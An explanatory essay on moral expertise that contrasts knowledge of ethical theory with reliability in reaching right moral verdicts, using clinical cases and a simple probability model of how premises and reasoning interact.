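# Expertise in Ethical Theory and Expertise in Knowing What Is Right

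## What are the two kinds of expertise?

Moral expertise is the idea that some people are better equipped than others to deal with moral questions. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, and the argument has become more practical over the last half-century as hospitals, companies and research bodies have taken on ethicists, who are trained in ethics and teach, research or advise on it. The term covers two abilities. One is a thorough knowledge of ethics as a subject, including its theories, arguments, concepts and literature. The other is being right more often than most people about what ought to be done. Philosophers disagree about whether the first ability brings the second.

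A hospital case helps to distinguish the two kinds of expertise. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in *Moral Expertise*, describe a 45-year-old man with gangrene in one leg who refuses an amputation above the knee, although the operation would probably extend his life and the infection now threatens to kill him. His wife begs the surgeon to operate. His son says that his father would rather die than live with a disability. In the original case, the man's capacity to decide has become unclear. Suppose instead that he is clearly competent, understands what will happen, and still refuses. Suppose also that the surgeon asks two people for advice.

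Ruth teaches moral philosophy. She can set out every argument about patients who refuse treatment: that a competent adult has authority over his own body, that doctors owe their patients benefit as well as respect, that people may misjudge what life with a disability would be like, and that turning down life-saving treatment is, or is not, a form of suicide. She knows who made each argument and how critics replied. Daniel has nursed on surgical wards for thirty years and has read none of this, but when a patient refuses treatment, he is usually right about what the staff ought to do. How anyone could establish that he is right is a hard question, but we will assume it for now. Must someone with Ruth's knowledge also have Daniel's ability, so that a hospital that hires her gets both?

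### Expertise in what?

Iltis and Sheehan (2016), in *Expertise, Ethics Expertise, and Clinical Ethics Consultation*, treat an expert as someone who knows or does something, X, better than non-experts do. This definition can identify experts only once someone specifies what X is and by what standard one person counts as better at it than another.

*Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) summarises an analogy with language that the moral philosopher Julia Driver drew in 2013. We can reasonably call a fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet all experts in the same language, but their skills don't necessarily go together. Many fluent speakers could not state any of the grammatical rules they follow. Someone looking for an expert in Spanish would need a fluent speaker to interpret at a trial, but a grammarian to explain the subjunctive.

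Expertise also depends on how much more someone knows than other people. Cholbi points out that almost everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people and in favour of keeping promises. A moral expert would have to know a good deal more than that.

**Expertise in ethical theory** is superior knowledge of the theories, arguments, concepts and literature of ethics, and skill in handling them. It covers normative ethics, which is the study of what is right, wrong, good or bad, and why. It also covers metaethics, which is the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true and how anyone could know them. Ruth has this expertise by the ordinary academic standard. Examiners and colleagues can tell whether she has stated Kant's view accurately or overlooked a published objection to it.

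If X stands for moral verdicts, the result is **expertise in moral verdicts**. A moral verdict is a judgement that a particular act or policy is right, wrong, permitted or required, such as the judgement that the surgeon must not operate on this man against his will. An expert of this kind is right about what ought to be done more often than most people are. Daniel is such an expert, at least on surgical wards. His expertise may be domain-specific, covering the moral questions of only one field. Cholbi notes that someone who gives trustworthy advice on the ethics of war or corporate accounting may be no more reliable than average elsewhere.

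The claim that someone is an expert in knowing what is right is much harder to defend than the claim that she is an expert in ethical theory. Iltis and Sheehan hold that anyone who makes it must explain what moral truth is and how people come to know it, or else explain why expertise in some other field makes a person a better judge of what ought to be done. We can agree that Ruth knows ethical theory without settling any of these questions.

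Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, divides expertise in nearly the same way, using the logical distinction between validity and soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. "Weak Moral Experts" know a range of moral positions that the philosophical community considers possibly correct, and can reliably work out what follows from each. "Strong Moral Experts" know the correct position, or at least reliably believe it, and so reach true conclusions. In the case of the man with gangrene, if a competent refusal always binds, the surgeon must not operate. If only the patient's future welfare counts, and he would come to value his life after the amputation, then perhaps the surgeon should operate. Ruth can confirm that both inferences hold and still have no idea which starting point is true, or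 be confident and mistaken about it.

### One without the other

Suppose Ruth has a colleague who has the same training and knows the literature equally well, but who concludes that the surgeon must operate, while Ruth thinks he must respect the refusal. One of them is wrong but is still as good a scholar as the other. A philosopher could even hold a mistaken theory throughout her career and apply it consistently to every case. Her skill would then make matters worse, since someone who applied the same theory less consistently might stop short of its worst conclusions.

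Daniel is the opposite. He can tell a patient's settled refusal from one caused by a bad night or a quarrel with the surgeon, and he gives each the weight it deserves. If the surgeon asks him for reasons, he says something like "he knows what he's turning down". He could not explain why that should matter more than saving the patient's life, or answer a clever opponent.

Some philosophers doubt that many people are like Daniel. Mintz-Woo grants that a person with perfect moral intuition might hold the correct position without ever having considered a rival, but he thinks this is unlikely and finds a moral prodigy harder to imagine than a chess or violin prodigy. But his remark is about people who have adopted a correct general position, and Daniel only has to get particular cases right.

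[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The remark bears on people who have adopted a correct general position, whereas Daniel only has to get cases right."]

Cholbi holds that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory, and that an expert's right answers must be no accident. Daniel would then not qualify, however good his record. But thirty years of right answers are hardly an accident, even if he cannot name their source. And Ruth could know all the candidate theories without knowing which is correct, as Cholbi requires. So even if Cholbi is right, a person can have expertise in ethical theory and lack expertise in moral verdicts.

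The two kinds of expertise can be different and still be related in practice. Knowing pharmacology is a different ability from curing patients, but it clearly helps with it. Expertise in ethical theory may likewise help people know what is right, as the philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972.

### How earlier classifications divide the ground

Much of this literature uses the bioethicist Bruce Weinstein's vocabulary. *What is an expert?* (Weinstein, 1993) distinguishes epistemic expertise, the capacity to give "strong justifications" for a range of propositions in a domain, from performative expertise, which is being good at doing something, as judged by the rules and virtues of the practice it belongs to. *The possibility of ethical expertise* (Weinstein, 1994) applies this distinction to ethics. Epistemic ethical expertise can be in descriptive ethics (what people believe about right and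 wrong), metaethics or normative ethics, while performative ethical expertise is expertise in living a good life.

Driver's division, as Cholbi reports it, also covers conduct. Expert judges are especially good at reaching correct moral judgements, expert practitioners act well more than others do, and expert analysts have greater insight into the nature of morality.

In *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi (2018) distinguish three senses of ethics expertise in the hospital services that advise patients, families and staff on moral questions in patient care. The first, which they call "unproblematic", is a good knowledge of ethical theories, concepts and arguments, of the relevant literature, guidelines and professional standards, and of some law. The second, normative expertise, is the ability to analyse a moral quandary, find plausible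 solutions and justify one of them with convincing arguments. The third is practical wisdom, which involves acting virtuously as second nature. They defend the first two for consultants and leave the third open.

| | Ethical theory | Unclear | Moral verdicts | Good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weinstein | Descriptive ethics, metaethics | Normative ethics | | Living a good life |
| Driver, in Cholbi | Analysts | | Judges | Practitioners |
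| Gasparetto and colleagues | "Unproblematic" knowledge | Normative expertise | | Practical wisdom |
| Mintz-Woo | Weak experts | | Strong experts | |

Good conduct is different from both kinds of expertise, since a surgeon can know that he ought to leave the man in peace but lack the nerve to face the family. Most claims on behalf of ethicists fall in the "unclear" column, so it deserves more attention.

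Weinstein's test picks out expertise in ethical theory if a "strong" justification is one that informed people find serious and hard to answer. Ruth can give an impressive justification for respecting the refusal and could give an equally impressive one for operating, so she passes the test on both sides of the question, even though at least one of her conclusions is false. Weinstein accepts that epistemic experts may legitimately disagree, which suits this reading.

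But "strong" could also mean that the justification makes its conclusion likely to be true. Then someone who passes the test reliably would also have expertise in moral verdicts. We would also need to know which arguments really support their conclusions before we could apply the test. Daniel fails on either reading because he can justify very little.

The second sense of expertise in Gasparetto and colleagues has the same ambiguity. A consultant is supposed to justify a solution "with convincing arguments", but people can be convinced by bad arguments. Gasparetto and colleagues also want the consultant to say which decision is best justified for a particular patient. This seems to require a correct verdict, although the skill they describe is largely skill in argument.

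Distinguishing knowing from acting does not remove the difficulty. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce distinguish people who are better placed to know about moral matters, and who guide others better, from people who behave better than most. They argue persuasively that someone can be either without being the other. But Ruth and Daniel both belong to the first group, she for what she knows about ethics and he for what he knows about the man in the bed.

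### The dispute over the name

Writers disagree about which kind of expert should be called an ethics expert. Iltis and Sheehan reserve the title for someone who is expert in knowing what ought to be done. They accept that clinical ethics consultants might be expert in some clear domains, but they doubt that this is one of them and conclude that nobody should call consultants ethics experts. Gasparetto and colleagues do call the consultant an expert, partly because of the "unproblematic" knowledge. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, an article in a Harvard bioethics journal, calls someone who can teach the history and theory of ethics an "academic moral expert", and uses "moral expertise" in the clinic to mean the ability to help others make better moral decisions.

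Mintz-Woo notes that other writers draw similar distinctions using the terms "ethical" and "moral", "semi" and "full", or "narrow" and "broad". The same term may have different meanings in different works.

Philosophers also disagree on the substance. Bina and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of more than four thousand philosophers from almost a hundred countries, a large majority of whom believed in moral expertise. Almost 40% credited philosophers with superior analytical skills on moral matters, and almost 50% credited them with both those skills and better knowledge of what is right on particular occasions. Because the respondents were judging their own profession, the survey is weak evidence that the larger group is correct, but it does show that people who say they believe in moral expertise mean different things by it.

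The choice of name affects how ethicists describe their own work. The philosophers interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not see themselves as ethics experts, apparently because they took the term to mean someone who knows right from wrong better than other people. Yet they had all joined their committees because of their knowledge or experience of ethics, and they broadly agreed that this background gave them something to contribute.

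One reason to adopt Iltis and Sheehan's strict usage is that a frightened family that hears "ethics expert" will probably expect someone who knows what to do. But "there are no ethics experts" can sound like a denial that ethicists know anything. Almassi (2019), in *Skepticism and Pluralism on Ethics Expertise*, says that scepticism about ethics expertise rests partly on the assumption that it is the same thing as ethicists' expertise. The longer names, "expertise in ethical theory" and "expertise in moral verdicts", avoid the problem because each states what the expertise is in.

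Distinguishing the two kinds of expertise also makes older sceptics easier to understand. Watson and Guidry-Grimes quote the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1952 that moral philosophers have no "special information" about ethics that other people lack, and that telling people what they ought to do is not part of their job. Broad had written a well-known survey of ethical theories, so he could consistently claim expertise in those theories while denying that it gave him any special authority on what a surgeon should do.

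## What do ethicists know that other people do not?

Expertise in ethical theory is partly knowledge and partly skill in using it. The knowledge begins with the main theories of right and wrong and the standard objections to them. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics reply that this would permit a surgeon to kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Kant held that we must act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. His critics object that he thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do, which is little help if good people would do different things. Ethicists also know how each theory's defenders answer these objections, and which answers raise new problems.

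Nathan Nobis, a philosopher at Morehouse College, lists the skills of people trained in ethics in Quillette's *Is Moral Expertise Possible?*, a set of short reader responses. They can work out exactly what an argument concludes, which premises its author states, and which unstated premises it depends on. They notice when a word has several meanings, such as "life" in disputes about when life begins. They also test general claims with counterexamples. Someone who claims we never have to help with problems we didn't cause, for instance, has to explain what a passer-by should do about a drowning child. Nobis adds that this expertise comes in degrees, so a good undergraduate course on abortion gives a student some of it. He also notes that someone who knows the arguments about capital punishment may know little about gun control.

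In *How Applied Should Applied Ethics Be?*, Davis (2017) describes much the same work and adds that philosophers build moral arguments into theories and occasionally invent new arguments. His example of invention is Sally Markowitz's 1990 argument that women have a right to abortion for as long as a sexist society denies them moral equality.

### A short argument about a ventilator

These skills are easier to see in use. *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care* (Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2012) describes a fictional patient based on real ones. Mr W is fifty, has pneumonia, and is too breathless and drowsy to say what he wants. The intensive care consultant telephones his wife, who says that he has a rapidly worsening neurological disease and that she doesn't believe he would want intensive care for a chest infection. The consultant decides not to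 admit him. But a junior doctor has misunderstood the instructions and already put Mr W on a ventilator, and the consultant is reluctant to take him off it.

Suppose a colleague argues as follows:

1. It would have been right not to put Mr W on the ventilator.
2. Therefore, it is right to take him off it.

Ruth, our moral philosopher, would start with the word "right", which, as Nobis points out, can mean *permitted* (not wrong to do) or *required* (wrong not to do). The consultant may leave the ventilator running if stopping it is only permitted, but not if it is required. The colleague could easily persuade everyone that the doctors were free to leave Mr W off the ventilator, and then conclude that they must now take him off, but the argument wouldn't support that conclusion. To avoid this confusion, we will use "right" to mean permitted throughout.

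There is still a gap, because the first line is about not starting a treatment and the second is about stopping one. Bioethicists call the missing premise the **equivalence thesis**. In Wilkinson and Savulescu's version, other things being equal, doctors may withdraw a treatment if it would have been permissible to withhold it, and the reverse also holds. The full argument is then:

1. The doctors were permitted to withhold the ventilator from Mr W.
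2. Other things being equal, doctors may withdraw any treatment that they were permitted to withhold.
3. Other things are equal, since nothing that matters morally has changed.
4. Therefore, the doctors are permitted to withdraw the ventilator.

This argument is valid. The equivalence thesis concerns only what doctors may do, so it would not be enough if "right" meant required. To conclude that doctors *must* stop, the colleague would need a further premise, such as that continuing a treatment is always wrong if starting it was wrong.

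Premise 3 is easy to overlook. Before Mr W went on the ventilator, he might well have died despite intensive care. Now that he is stable, he has a reasonable chance of getting over the infection. This change is important if the consultant decided against the ventilator because it probably wouldn't work, but perhaps not if he did so because Mr W would not have wanted it. Ruth would need to ask the consultant which it was.

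Premise 2 has a lot of support. The American Medical Association (AMA) grants in *Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2022) that there may be an emotional difference between not starting treatment and stopping it, but a summary of its code recognises no ethical difference. Wilkinson and Savulescu cite a review in which 28 of the 29 guidelines that mentioned the question treated the two as ethically or legally equivalent. They also imagine a power cut that stops a ventilator. If it were permissible for doctors to leave it off, but not to have switched it off themselves, whether the patient lives would depend on an accident.

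The most familiar objection is that a doctor who switches off a ventilator kills the patient, while a doctor who never switches it on only lets him die. One reply is that both doctors let the patient die. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, calls this the "Standard View" and defends it against its usual critics, though he thinks it still has problems. Another reply, which the philosopher James Rachels defended in 1975, is that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Ruth would warn the consultant that accepting Rachels's reply also means giving up a common reason for forbidding lethal injections.

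Wilkinson and Savulescu discuss a subtler objection, made by Daniel Sulmasy and Jeremy Sugarman in 1994. It holds that a patient already receiving a treatment has some claim to keep it, so taking it away is worse than never providing it, unless he gives up the claim. Critics replied that this merely restates the belief that withdrawing is worse. Wilkinson and Savulescu suggest a better version, on which doctors owe more to patients they have begun to treat. But they point out that an emergency doctor who is busy taking one patient's history still can't ignore another patient's cardiac arrest.

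Even if Sulmasy and Sugarman are right, their objection may not affect Mr W, because his wife's account suggests that he would give up any claim to the ventilator. The objection matters more when a patient wants to stay on a ventilator and someone with a better chance of survival needs it.

Ruth could also describe less common positions. Some doctors would rather start a treatment and stop it later than never start it, because a day or two of treatment shows how well it works. On a common interpretation, Orthodox Jewish law forbids physical interventions that hasten a dying patient's death, so engineers have built ventilators that run on timers. When the timer runs out, staff can decline to restart the machine, though they could not have switched it off themselves. By this point the consultant would know which premises he has to accept or reject and what each choice commits him to, but Ruth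 would not have told him whether to take Mr W off the ventilator.

### Why few people dispute this expertise

Other people can check Ruth's work without agreeing with her about Mr W. A colleague who is certain that the ventilator must stay on can still confirm that the four-line argument is valid. To show that it is invalid, he would have to describe a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Anyone can check Ruth's account of what Sulmasy and Sugarman argued by reading their article. Nobody has such a straightforward way to check a verdict about the ventilator.

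Davis calls a philosopher in this role a "resource", someone who can say with authority what Augustine's theory of virtue implies about a case without telling anyone what to do. Checking what a theory says does not settle every question about it. Davis notes that philosophers still argue about central features of Kant's and Mill's theories more than a century after they appeared. But two scholars can disagree about what Kant meant even if both think his ethics is mistaken.

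The philosopher Kai Nielsen, whom Mintz-Woo quotes, denied that philosophers have any technique for moral problems that a lawyer, a novelist or a historian lacks. Mintz-Woo concedes that other people can reason carefully too, but answers that few people outside philosophy know the competing moral theories in detail. He also cites recent research in which studying philosophy predicted stronger reasoning skills. Earlier studies could not show whether philosophy courses improve people's reasoning or attract people who already reason well, though the difference need not matter to a hospital that wants someone to check its arguments.

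### Where moral judgement comes in

Ruth can find a missing premise without any view about right and wrong, but judging the objections to that premise without such a view is much harder. One of the general claims Nobis would test is that only rational beings can have moral rights. The obvious counterexample is a newborn baby. But this example refutes the claim only if we already judge that babies have rights, and someone who denied that they do would be making a terrible moral mistake rather than a logical one.

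Testing a whole theory also requires moral judgement. Davis expects a good theory to be consistent, to fit what we know of the natural world and to give fairly definite answers about how to act. He expects those answers to be plausible in general as well, and nobody can call an answer about abortion plausible without making a moral judgement.

Disagreement about the equivalence thesis depends on such judgements too. Wilkinson and Savulescu report that only 37% of 148 Swedish intensive care staff in a 1992 survey, and 20% of British nurses in the mid-1990s, saw no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment. They suspect a bias towards leaving things as they are. In an experiment, 125 American chest physicians were twice as likely to continue a treatment of dubious value that someone had already started as to start it themselves. But according to *Withdrawal Aversion and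 the Equivalence Test*, the bioethicist Lars Ursin thinks that supporters of equivalence show too little respect for the intuitions of practising staff. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because treating stopping and not starting differently is a bias only if the difference doesn't matter morally.

More doctors may since have come to see withholding and withdrawing treatment as ethically equivalent. In *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues (2026) found that 89% of respondents saw no ethical difference between the two. But the survey was about critically ill children, and only 55 of the 360 doctors contacted completed it, so it is a poor comparison with 1992. Even a real change of opinion would not show that the doctors of 1992 were wrong.

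Some philosophers conclude that their colleagues are no better than other people at weighing moral arguments. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, report Christopher Cowley's view that the main arguments about euthanasia are well known, and that philosophers rely on intuition like everyone else when they decide that one consideration outweighs another. They also discuss Bernward Gesang, who calls moral philosophers "semi-experts". He thinks their judgements are better founded than other people's, but that they can't tell a layperson "your opinion is false" as a physicist could, because moral judgements rest partly on intuitions that philosophers and laypeople share. So although checking arguments is clearly part of expertise in ethical theory, there is no sharp line between weighing them and giving a verdict on what is right.

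### What eight philosophers say they contribute

Philosophers who work alongside doctors and lawyers tend to claim the skills that others can check. For *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, Charlotte Gauckler searched the membership lists of German committees that decide whether medical studies may go ahead. She found only about ten members who had a degree in philosophy but not in medicine, and seven of them agreed to take part. She recruited an eighth philosopher from the national committee on stem cell research. In autumn 2018 she interviewed each of them for 40 to 60 minutes, then sorted what they said about their role into themes.

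The philosophers mentioned knowledge of ethical principles, debates and publications, and skill in sorting out positions and checking texts for clarity and coherence. One said that a philosopher can notice when a discussion focuses on one value and neglects those that compete with it. Several felt responsible for the information sheets that patients read before joining a study. Philosophers are used to spotting loaded phrasing, and since they aren't doctors, they can also judge whether a patient would understand the sheet. They didn't think the committee needed specifically philosophical skills every day, but they expected those skills to help with unprecedented questions. One admitted that the other members also knew the basic principles of research ethics.

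The ethicists disclaimed any authority over right and wrong. They also said that their own moral theories hardly mattered, and that a utilitarian and a Kantian would do the same job. This may have as much to do with how the committees worked as with philosophy, since they took most of their principles from outside documents such as the Declaration of Helsinki (an international statement of research ethics), and members seldom debated fundamental questions.

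The interviewees disagreed about whether their knowledge was philosophical. One argued in meetings from medical guidelines rather than from Kant, and thought an online postgraduate course in medical ethics would teach the little Kant the job required. Another thought anyone with a philosophy degree was qualified in principle. Those who separated medical ethics from philosophy generally worked in medical ethics departments, while philosophy professors tended not to separate them. Gauckler suggests that workplace culture may partly explain the disagreement.

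Eight interviews are too few to show what philosophers on committees are like in general. Gauckler acknowledges that questions about how much philosophers matter may have made some of them defensive. And because she interviewed only the philosophers, her study can't show whether they improved their committees' decisions.

### Knowledge that comes from a community

Priaulx and colleagues think that expertise consists largely of **tacit knowledge**, which people use without being able to put all of it into words. An online course might teach a newcomer about Kant, but it probably wouldn't teach them when to press a point in a meeting or which worries about a study are serious. Priaulx and colleagues take this account from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who hold that people acquire tacit knowledge by spending time in a group that already has it. After three decades of talking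 with gravitational-wave physicists, Collins still can't do their physics, but he can discuss parts of it as they do.

On this account, expertise need not be rare. Almost everyone who grows up in Britain becomes an expert speaker of English. Similarly, almost everyone acquires some moral expertise, because ordinary life constantly calls for moral judgements. Priaulx and colleagues don't infer that everyone judges equally well. They also recognise a specialist expertise in making moral decisions on committees, which members gain by serving, whether or not they are philosophers.

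Philosophers have tacit knowledge of their own, such as a sense of which journal articles to take seriously and how critics usually attack a certain type of argument. This makes them experts in moral philosophy, but to be good at deciding what to do, they also need to know how to apply what they have read to the problem in front of them. This would explain why Ruth might flounder at her first committee meeting, and how Daniel, the surgical nurse, could have learned many things in thirty years that he can't put into words.

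Priaulx and colleagues' claim that reading alone cannot transfer the tacit knowledge experts need is less convincing now than it was in 2014. They argued that speaking a language takes a lot of tacit knowledge, and that otherwise fluent robots would already surround us. Large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, now write fluently. Perhaps people can learn more of a community's tacit knowledge from its writings than Priaulx and colleagues supposed.

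A more serious difficulty is that a community can be wrong. Priaulx and colleagues accept that some people exercise moral judgement better than others, but time spent in a group doesn't show who they are. Suppose Daniel had trained on a ward where the staff routinely overrode patients' refusals. He would have learned, without being told, when to stop listening to a patient. He would have just as much tacit knowledge, but he would help take the man with gangrene to the operating theatre against his will.

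## Does knowing ethical theory lead to better verdicts?

In the mid-twentieth century, most leading moral philosophers in Britain thought it was a mistake to look to their subject for guidance. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, finds the clearest case in a 1949 essay by A. J. Ayer. Ayer believed that moral judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false, so someone who calls stealing wrong is voicing disapproval of it. In his view, a moral philosopher explains what people are doing when they make such judgements, without taking a position on how anyone should act. Ayer thought it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for any type of philosopher to pose as the champion of virtue.

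If Ayer was right, nobody has expertise in moral verdicts, because there is nothing to be right about. But other philosophers avoided practical questions for different reasons. C. D. Broad's remark that moral philosophers have no "special information" about right and wrong first appeared in 1940 and was reprinted in 1952. In 1930, he had written that the theory of right action can no more teach us to act rightly than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight can teach us to play golf. The comparison works better for conduct than for verdicts, because someone who knows the mathematics may have a terrible swing and still predict correctly where a ball will land.

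Bertrand Russell often wrote about practical questions, from sexual morality to nuclear disarmament, but did not count this work as philosophy. He thought a person who calls something good is trying to make others desire it, and he compared his own books on ethical subjects to preaching.

### Singer's argument

Singer, then a young lecturer at Oxford, attacked this view in a short article, *Moral Experts* (1972). He first considers why anyone would deny that moral expertise is possible. One reason is that anyone's moral views are as good as anyone else's, but he thinks few philosophers still believed this, if many ever had. He takes an argument from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle more seriously. Ryle pointed out that people don't forget the difference between right and wrong as they might forget a date. They can only stop caring about it. He concluded that telling right from wrong isn't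 really a matter of knowledge, and that an honest man is not an expert in anything.

Singer replies that honesty and charity are fairly simple when they don't conflict. But if a wealthy man overpays me, should I tell him or give the extra money to famine relief? I may care very much about doing right and still not know the answer, and many well-meaning people in history have done the wrong thing.

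His own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Our society's moral code may be mistaken, and on many questions there is no agreed code.
2. So a morally good person has to think some questions out.
3. This requires gathering information, deciding which of it is relevant, combining it with a basic moral position, and guarding against bias. None of these is easy.
4. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well, and has plenty of time, can be expected to reach a "soundly based conclusion" more often than someone who has neither advantage.
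5. Moral philosophers have both advantages.
6. Therefore, moral philosophers can be expected to reach soundly based conclusions more often than most people.

Singer's example is whether to eat meat. To answer this, a person needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether the world would have more food without meat production. She then has to combine these facts with her moral views. She might calculate which choice produces the most happiness, imagine herself in the position of everyone affected, or weigh conflicting duties. Whichever method she uses, she should keep in mind that liking the taste of meat may bias her.

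Much of this is hard to deny. The fifth premise is the easiest to question, since a philosopher who specialises in Kant may know less about slaughterhouses than a vet does, and many philosophers are short of time. Mintz-Woo objects to counting time towards expertise at all. If two people reach the same conclusions from the same starting points, the slower one is not the greater expert, and expert cooks and chess players are usually quicker than beginners. Singer can accept this, because his argument only requires that having time makes people more reliable, and Mintz-Woo agrees that it often helps them acquire the relevant knowledge.

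Singer writes at one point of "the right decision, or at least a soundly based decision", so he knows that the two can differ. A conclusion may rest on good information and careful reasoning and still be wrong because the basic moral position behind it is wrong. Singer's argument does not settle which basic moral position is right. It therefore supports the claim that philosophers reason better about moral questions, but a further step is needed to show that they have expertise in moral verdicts.

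In his 2015 lecture, Singer quotes his 1972 article, in which he credits philosophers with understanding moral concepts and the logic of moral argument, and calls clarity "an aid to sound argument". He stands by this but thinks he may have misread Broad, who had said that clergymen, politicians and leader-writers were already telling people what to do quite "adequately". Singer now takes this remark as ironic. Broad was homosexual and in 1958 signed a letter to *The Times* in favour of legalising homosexual acts, a reform that few clergymen supported.

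In his article, Broad also did what he said philosophers had no business doing. The article was about the wartime tribunals that judged whether men who refused military service were acting on conscience. Broad argued that this was almost impossible to judge, and that the difficulty was a strong reason against exempting conscientious objectors at all. He also thought that moral philosophers should clear up confusions in people's moral beliefs and see whether the beliefs form a coherent system, which is how Singer describes much of his own work. But Singer's original reading was partly fair, because Broad later declined to write about nuclear weapons, doubting that philosophy had anything to contribute.

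### When better reasoning makes verdicts worse

An example shows what the missing step involves. Suppose that Ruth, our moral philosopher, considers a hundred cases in which a surgeon must either operate or not, and that exactly one of these verdicts is right in each case. Her starting premises support the right verdict in 70 cases. She reasons correctly from her premises 80% of the time, whether or not they support the right verdict, and when she makes a mistake she reaches the opposite verdict to the one they support.

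Ruth will be right in 56 cases (80% of 70) because her premises and her reasoning are both good. She will also be right in 6 of the other 30, where her premises support the wrong verdict but a slip in her reasoning cancels the error. For example, she might wrongly believe that doctors must prolong life whatever the patient wants, overlook that an amputation would prolong this patient's life, and so conclude correctly that the surgeon must not operate. Altogether, she will be right in 62 cases.

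Let *p* be the chance that her premises favour the right verdict, and *r* the chance that she reasons correctly from them. Then:

chance of a right verdict = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

Suppose that further study raises *r* from 0.8 to 0.95. Ruth's chance of being right rises from 0.62 to 0.68. But if her premises had favoured the right verdict in only 40% of cases, the same study would have lowered her chance from 0.44 to 0.41, because she would have made fewer of the slips that led her to the right verdict when her premises favoured the wrong one.

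| Chance that the premises favour the right verdict | Right verdicts when *r* = 0.8 | Right verdicts when *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

When there are two possible verdicts, each extra percentage point of *r* changes the chance of a right verdict by 2*p* − 1 points. Better reasoning therefore helps only if the premises are more often right than wrong. It makes no difference when *p* is one half, and it lowers the chance of a right verdict when *p* is below that. Even perfect reasoning can't raise that chance above *p*.

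Real cases can have more than two possible verdicts. The surgeon could amputate above the knee, amputate below it, or leave the leg alone, and someone with bad premises who makes a slip may reach a different wrong answer. If there are three verdicts, and a slip is equally likely to lead to either of the other two, the turning point falls to one third. With *p* at 0.4, better reasoning would then raise the chance of a right verdict slightly, from 0.38 to 0.395. In general, better reasoning helps only if the premises do better than a blind guess.

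The example also treats slips as random, but people often reject a theory's worst conclusions because they find them horrifying. If such reactions are usually right, training that teaches people to override them would do more harm than the formula implies.

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, thinks our premises are better than guesses. He imagines a society whose members are so biased that they judge moral questions much less reliably than chance. Someone there who was only slightly worse than chance would be far more reliable than her neighbours, but we would hesitate to call her an expert. Lohmar says that we make many mistakes too, but that we do at least somewhat better than chance and are not as helpless with moral questions as we are with quantum physics.

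The usual moral premises are plausibly reliable for moral questions in general, because so many of those questions are easy. Almost everyone knows, for example, that it is wrong to push a stranger under a train. But people consult ethicists about hard cases, which may be hard partly because the usual premises lead to the wrong answer. A nineteenth-century defender of slavery could have been right about promises, theft and murder, but a course in logic would only have made his views on slavery more consistent.

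### Does training improve the premises too?

For someone who already reasons well, better premises improve verdicts more than better reasoning does. If the reliability of their reasoning, *r*, is 0.95, raising the reliability of their premises, *p*, from 0.7 to 0.8 lifts the chance of a right verdict from 0.68 to 0.77, while perfecting their reasoning would lift it only to 0.70. Whether ethical theory leads to better verdicts therefore depends heavily on whether studying it gives people better premises.

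Lohmar offers the fullest argument that knowing ethical theory leads to better verdicts. He begins with a decision most people have faced, such as how much to give to charity. We gather facts, compare similar cases, ask whether self-interest is swaying us, and talk to people we respect. We do this because we expect it to improve our judgment, and afterwards we can often see what was wrong with our first reaction. So our future selves are sometimes more reliable than we are. Lohmar suggests starting with future selves because we don't resent being told that they know better.

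Lohmar then imagines an average person becoming a philosopher in stages. He assumes that she already has all the relevant facts about charities, so any improvement must come from something else. First, she gets some of the best hours of her week to think about the question, though new considerations occur to her less often after a while. Next, she gets the literature and the skill to assess it, including Singer's comparison between distant children in poverty and a child drowning in a nearby pond, and critics' responses to it. Finally, she presents her ideas to others with the same training, and she revises her view in response to their objections. Lohmar finds it highly plausible that each stage makes her significantly more reliable.

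Several of these activities could improve her premises as well as her reasoning. A person who has only thought about charity from the giver's side may start from better premises once she has considered it from the side of people who need help. The literature may also show her alternatives she would never have thought of. Singer's "soundly based" conclusions are more likely to be true if thinking them out also corrects the moral position they start from.

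Each stage would also feel like progress to someone whose premises were getting worse. If the colleagues who criticise her work all share her mistaken theory, they will catch her inconsistencies but miss her worst error, and she will leave the seminar more confident. Lohmar accepts that philosophers probably have some biases, but he thinks it unlikely that these are so strong, and so peculiar to philosophers, that their extra reflection and discussion do no good. The most likely one is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and he expects argument with colleagues to counteract it. But that works only to the extent that the colleagues disagree. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) also describes an experiment in which the way researchers framed a case affected the intuitive judgements of moral philosophers as well as laypeople.

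Philosophers do disagree a great deal, which guards against shared error but also limits how reliable they can be. Mintz-Woo notes that moral philosophers with access to the same information still reach widely different positions. If they split 60 to 40 over a yes-or-no question, at most 60% of them can be right. But that doesn't settle how they compare with the public. If 80% of other people give the wrong answer, philosophers would be more reliable even if the 40% were the ones who were right.

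Universities also reward good reasoning much more directly than good premises. In his lecture, Singer says that teachers grade essays on the quality of the argument, not on whether they agree with the conclusion. He makes this point to distinguish practical ethics from preaching. Grading this way is fair to students, but it means that a student who believes a false moral theory can still graduate with top marks.

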